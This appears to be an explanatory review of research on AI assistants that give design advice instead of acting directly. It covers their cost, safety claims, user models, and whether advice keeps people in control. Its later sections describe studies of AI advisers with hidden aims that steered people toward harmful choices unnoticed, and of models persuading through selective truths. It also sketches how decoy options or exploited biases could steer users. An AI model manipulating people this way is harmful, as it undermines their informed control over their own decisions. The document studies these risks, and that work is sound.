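A day-trip run took an average of 10 hours and 10 minutes of processor time with AIAD, 13 hours and 46 minutes with the hybrid version, and 3 hours and 19 minutes with partial automation. Over 30 interactions, AIAD averaged about 20 minutes per recommendation, including the time to simulate the user. The stock task was quicker, at 3 hours and 12 minutes per run, or about 4 minutes per step. Using many processors at once could shorten the wait, but the tested version was far too slow for someone planning a trip on an ordinary computer. De Peuter and colleagues had written in 2021 that planning advice in real time would require new methods.

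Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant avoids much of this delay because it does most of its computing during training. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off its search during play and let the trained network choose its actions. The player needed 158 building actions with either version, compared with 200 when working alone. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it. These results show that inferring a complicated goal during a task need not be slow. They don't show that AIAD would work with people, because Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant builds directly instead of giving advice.

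In the news item from Aalto University, De Peuter estimates that AI assistance saves about one-third of the designer's effort in the simulated trip-planning task. The same item highlights a broader claim, that AI-assisted design "can save one-third of a designer's effort". The AAAI paper reports no such figure, and none of its experiments measured the effort of a human designer.

De Peuter also says in the news item that this kind of assistance will probably not be used to design handbags or cars, because it costs too much to represent and evaluate a one-off design in a form an AI system can use. He considers drug design more promising, since the chemistry stays the same from one drug to the next and researchers can reuse the system.

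## Does advice keep the person in control?

De Peuter and Kaski argue for advice over automation in four steps:

1. Considering a piece of advice takes the user little effort.
2. Users reject bad advice.
3. The assistant's user model is accurate enough to find good advice that the user will accept.
4. Advice therefore helps users while leaving them in control.

De Peuter and Kaski call the user's control a minimum requirement wherever safety is a concern. They also describe advice as a promising solution to value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. If the assistant has the wrong idea of the goal, the user can refuse its advice. An assistant that works on the task directly needs closer supervision. De Peuter and colleagues objected in 2021 that in assistance games the human has to watch the assistant carefully and correct its mistakes.

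### What the "safety guarantees" cover

De Peuter and Kaski write in the AAAI paper that the hybrid version loses some of the "safety guarantees" of plain AIAD, but the paper contains no theorem about safety. AIAD does guarantee that the user makes every change, because the assistant cannot change the task itself, but this doesn't ensure that the user ends up better off.

The user model also implies a limit on the harm that one bad recommendation can do. Very bad advice does little harm on average because hardly anyone takes it. The most harmful advice is bad enough to matter but not bad enough for the user to spot reliably. If a recommendation is worth d less than the user's own choice, the switching formula gives an average loss of

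d / (1 + exp(β₂·d))

which never exceeds about 0.28/β₂. With β₂ at 20, the limit is 0.014, equivalent on the day trip to about ten minutes at stops that fully match the user's interests. With β₂ at 2, it is 0.14, or 100 minutes. The protection therefore depends on how well the user judges advice. The limit also applies only to value as the user sees it. Someone who misjudges how a new stop will change the route may accept advice that looks good but isn't.

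In the hybrid version, the assistant makes some of the changes itself. It uses its own estimate of its uncertainty to choose between advising and acting, so it also chooses which decisions the user gets to make. In the day trip task, the user can remove an unwanted stop later with an extra interaction, but in the stock task nobody can undo a production run.

### The effort of judging advice

How much effort it takes to consider advice depends on how the assistant presents it. In 2021, De Peuter and colleagues proposed that each recommendation should come with a preview. A traveller deciding whether to add the Eiffel Tower to a trip would see the new route on a map, along with the extra distance and cost. This would spare people from imagining the result, which they often do badly. In the AAAI paper, the assistant only names an action, and considering it takes the simulated user no effort.

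Even easy advice becomes a nuisance if most of it is useless. On the day trip, users accepted more of AIAD's recommendations over the first five interactions, as the assistant learned about their goals and biases. The acceptance rate held steady until about the tenth interaction, then fell sharply. De Peuter and Kaski think the assistant was running out of good stops to recommend, because randomly chosen recommendations also became less acceptable around this point. Once the trip was full, few recommendations were worth making, but a real person would still have had to consider one at every step.

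An assistant that can stay silent avoids this problem. In *More Than Irrational*, a 2026 AAAI paper from Kaski's group, the assistant is penalized for each hint, partly to reflect the user's mental effort. It learned to give few hints to users with good memory.

### Whether people reject bad advice

De Peuter and Kaski designed their simulated users to reject most bad advice, but the simulated users in *More Than Irrational* respond to advice differently. Each user has to look at an object in a room, remember it, and walk to the matching object at one end of a T-shaped maze. At every step, they may forget what they saw. The assistant knows which end is correct and can suggest a move, remind the user of something they saw earlier, or do nothing.

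These users follow a suggested move whenever they are unsure enough about what to do, however good or bad the suggestion is, and they always believe reminders. The researchers chose these rules because they think people tend to accept guidance when uncertain and to trust facts from a reliable system. In the maze this does no harm, because the assistant knows the right answer. But if an assistant were wrong about the goal, such users would follow its bad advice when they were least able to judge it.

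In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well real people resist bad advice. They randomly assigned 233 participants to talk with one of three AI advisers about hypothetical financial or emotional decisions. One tried to help, another had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and the third had that aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, such as handling a conflict, the harmful options included blaming oneself and withdrawing from the problem.

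Participants rated the options before and after the conversation. In the emotional scenarios, they switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative adviser and 41.5% with the one that also had tactics, compared with 12.8% with the helpful adviser. They switched to the good option in 11.7%, 13.0% and 28.2% of cases respectively. Most participants didn't notice anything wrong, and 86.4% found the manipulative adviser helpful, compared with 87.1% for the helpful one.

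These participants had the same formal control as AIAD's users, since the adviser could only talk and they made the decision. The comparison is imperfect because the manipulative advisers argued for bad options, whereas AIAD's assistant suggests an action it calculates to be good for the user. Participants may also have been less careful because the decisions were hypothetical. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that people will reliably catch an adviser's errors.

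### When good advice leaves people worse off

Rejecting good advice can also harm users. In Dieckow and Murena's two-move task, the best plan is to go right twice. Recommending this plan leaves a novice worse off than no help if they accept some suggestions but fewer than half. The novice does worst at an acceptance probability α of 0.25, earning 0.44 instead of the 0.50 they would earn alone by going left.

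This user can refuse any advice, and the assistant always recommends the best move. The user is harmed by following only part of the plan, because the first move to the right is worthwhile only if the second follows. Being able to refuse advice therefore doesn't guarantee that users do at least as well as they would alone. Dieckow and Murena also cite earlier studies in which teams of humans and AI systems often did worse than individuals, especially at making decisions.

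An assistant can avoid this harm by planning around the user's likely responses, as AIAD's does. In the two-move task, it would recommend going left when α is low, and the user would earn 0.5 whether or not they accepted. Dieckow and Murena state a general lemma that if the assistant knows how the user behaves and plans its suggestions accordingly, the user can expect to do at least as well as they would alone. They omit the proof for lack of space, but the basic reason is that in any situation, at least one action is no worse than what the user would do on average, so the assistant can suggest that action.

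The lemma doesn't cover a user the assistant still has to learn about. Dieckow and Murena studied this case in a simulated grid, where reaching a target earned 1 and each step cost 0.01. Landmarks attracted or repelled the user, so the user didn't always take the shortest route. The researchers first gave the assistant full knowledge of the user. Across 20 randomly generated sets of likes and dislikes, planning around the user earned more on average than recommending the best move, and its results varied less. The advantage was largest when users seldom accepted suggestions.

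De Peuter and Kaski then used a grid with strongly repellent areas and had the assistant infer both the user's habits and the user's willingness to accept suggestions. For α up to 0.3, it did significantly better than an assistant that always recommended the best move, and it matched an oracle. When the user moved at random, which didn't fit the assistant's model, the two kinds of advice did about equally well.

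In the earlier test of model errors, the assistant did worst when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept. The two-move task shows why. An assistant that believes α is 0.8 will recommend going right twice, expecting the user to earn 0.74. If α is really 0.25, the user will earn 0.44.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant has an easier task than AIAD's because it knows the reward function. It can treat a user's dislike of a landmark as an obstacle on the way to the target. Without that knowledge, AIAD's assistant may mistake a genuine wish for a bias and try to work around it.

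### Whether the user model is good enough

In Aalto University's news item, De Peuter explains that a user model based on cognitive science replaces big data. The assistant therefore needs to learn much less about each user, but it also has little data that could reveal mistakes in the model. De Peuter and colleagues argued in 2021 that a user model can be useful without being perfect, and noted that other interactive systems had succeeded with fairly simple models. The AAAI paper left this claim largely untested.

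AIAD's user model uses the standard choice rule for the user's first idea. De Peuter and Kaski had defended the rule as useful and practical. In a 2024 paper, *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, De Peuter, Zhu, Kaski and others called it practical but unrealistic, because adding an option can change how people choose between the others.

In their invented example, 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. After the organiser adds a London trip without coffee, 40% choose London with coffee. The standard rule doesn't allow this, because under it a new option takes some probability from every existing one. But researchers have observed such shifts in many experiments.

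De Peuter and colleagues replaced the rule with one based on an earlier cognitive model. In that model, people know only roughly how much they would value each option. They also compare the options on features such as price or free coffee, sometimes wrongly, and use both kinds of evidence to choose the option that seems best. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, which counts slightly in its favour, so more people choose it even though their underlying preferences haven't changed.

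Calculating these choices exactly would take too long because it requires averaging over every impression a person might have formed. The researchers therefore trained one neural network to estimate how good each option would seem, given a person's impressions, and another to predict the resulting choices. They call this model the *Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate*, or CRCS. An extended version, LC-CRCS, also lets the features of the available options affect how much weight people give to other features, an idea taken from a rival model called LCL.

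The table shows how well each model predicted human choices held back from training. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Choices between | Standard rule | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts, by compactness | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
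| Alternative-fuel cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties, by value | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

CRCS beat the standard rule on all four sets of choices, and LC-CRCS was significantly better than all the older models on three of them. LCL did best on the car choices, perhaps because there were too few examples to train CRCS properly.

The gains in prediction were modest, but the models differed much more in the preferences they inferred. For the voting districts, the researchers compared the rankings implied by each model with rankings that people had made separately, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The standard rule scored 0.16, LCL 0.29 and CRCS 0.62, even though LCL had predicted people's choices between districts better than CRCS. An assistant could therefore predict its user's responses well and still infer the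 wrong goal.

CRCS also worked well with little data. For each of 75 people in the rental-property study, the researchers revealed 25 recorded answers one at a time, picking the most informative. Both versions of CRCS predicted each person's other choices significantly better than the older models. However, each choice was separate and nobody was giving advice, so the results show that a better user model is possible, but not that it would improve AIAD.

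Some biases also take longer to identify than a single task allows. *More Than Irrational* treats apparently irrational behaviour as a sensible response to a faulty memory. In the maze, a user with a perfect memory looks at the object once and goes straight to the correct end. One with a 40% chance of forgetting at each step stays to look at it several times, and one with a 70% chance sometimes goes back to check. A user who forgets immediately guesses without looking.

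The inference program estimated such users' rate of forgetting from their behavior, to within 0.01 on average after 100 steps. Its initial error fell by 90% within 45 steps, but this took several trips through the maze. Users with forgetting rates of 0.4 and 0.6 behaved so similarly that it took time to tell them apart. The program also had an exact model of how memory fades in these users, and had to estimate only the rate. An architect designing a single house would give an assistant less evidence, and nobody could supply an exact model of the architect's memory.

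### Persuading without informing

De Peuter and Kaski argue that an assistant that gives advice has to be understandable, because it has to convince the user. But they warn that an assistant with a highly accurate user model could find ways to weaken the user's control, for example by exploiting the user's biases.

AIAD's assistant plans around biases, for example by leading an anchored traveller to a distant stop by way of a nearer one. This helps someone who would enjoy the distant stop. But suppose an architect rejects a pavilion because they want a compact house, and the assistant mistakes the rejection for anchoring. It may then lead the architect towards the pavilion in small steps. The architect can refuse any step, which would help correct the mistake, but they might accept several that each seem reasonable without seeing where they lead.

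Planning of this kind could also serve someone else's aims. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used neural-network models of human choice to create artificial opponents that steered people towards target patterns of behaviour. Their three experiments covered choosing between actions, holding back a response and making social decisions.

The trips to Paris and London show how an assistant could steer people without lying. A travel company that wanted to sell more London trips could have its assistant also list the London trip without coffee. AIAD recommends only one action at a time, but De Peuter and colleagues' 2021 proposal would make this possible because it allows a short list of recommendations.

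Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, studied a game in which a persuader tries to get someone to choose proposal A from three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals' effects, while the other person is missing four of them. The other person initially prefers C. They would prefer B if they learned everything, but A if they learned only two particular facts. The persuader can therefore win by telling the truth selectively. The other person makes their own decision, for reasons they understand, but would have decided differently with all the facts.

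Moore and colleagues tested human persuaders and o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if it could see what the target knew and valued. If it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. With human targets, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the targets knew and valued. The researchers suggest that o3 relied on rhetoric instead of careful planning around each person's beliefs.

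Sabour and colleagues similarly found that adding psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched to harmful options. An assistant may therefore be able to weaken people's control without the highly accurate user model that worries De Peuter and Kaski. Its success at convincing people also doesn't show that they understand their options.

AIAD's assistant has no hidden aim, because it plans for its estimate of the user's own reward. But that reward depends only on the user's actions and their results, so two recommendations that lead to the same action score equally well, even if one helps the user understand the choice and the other exploits a bias. *More Than Irrational* offers one way to distinguish them, by penalizing its assistant less for reminding users of something they saw than for telling them what to do. This encourages the assistant to supply information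 and leave the decision to the user. It generally told users what to do only when they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.
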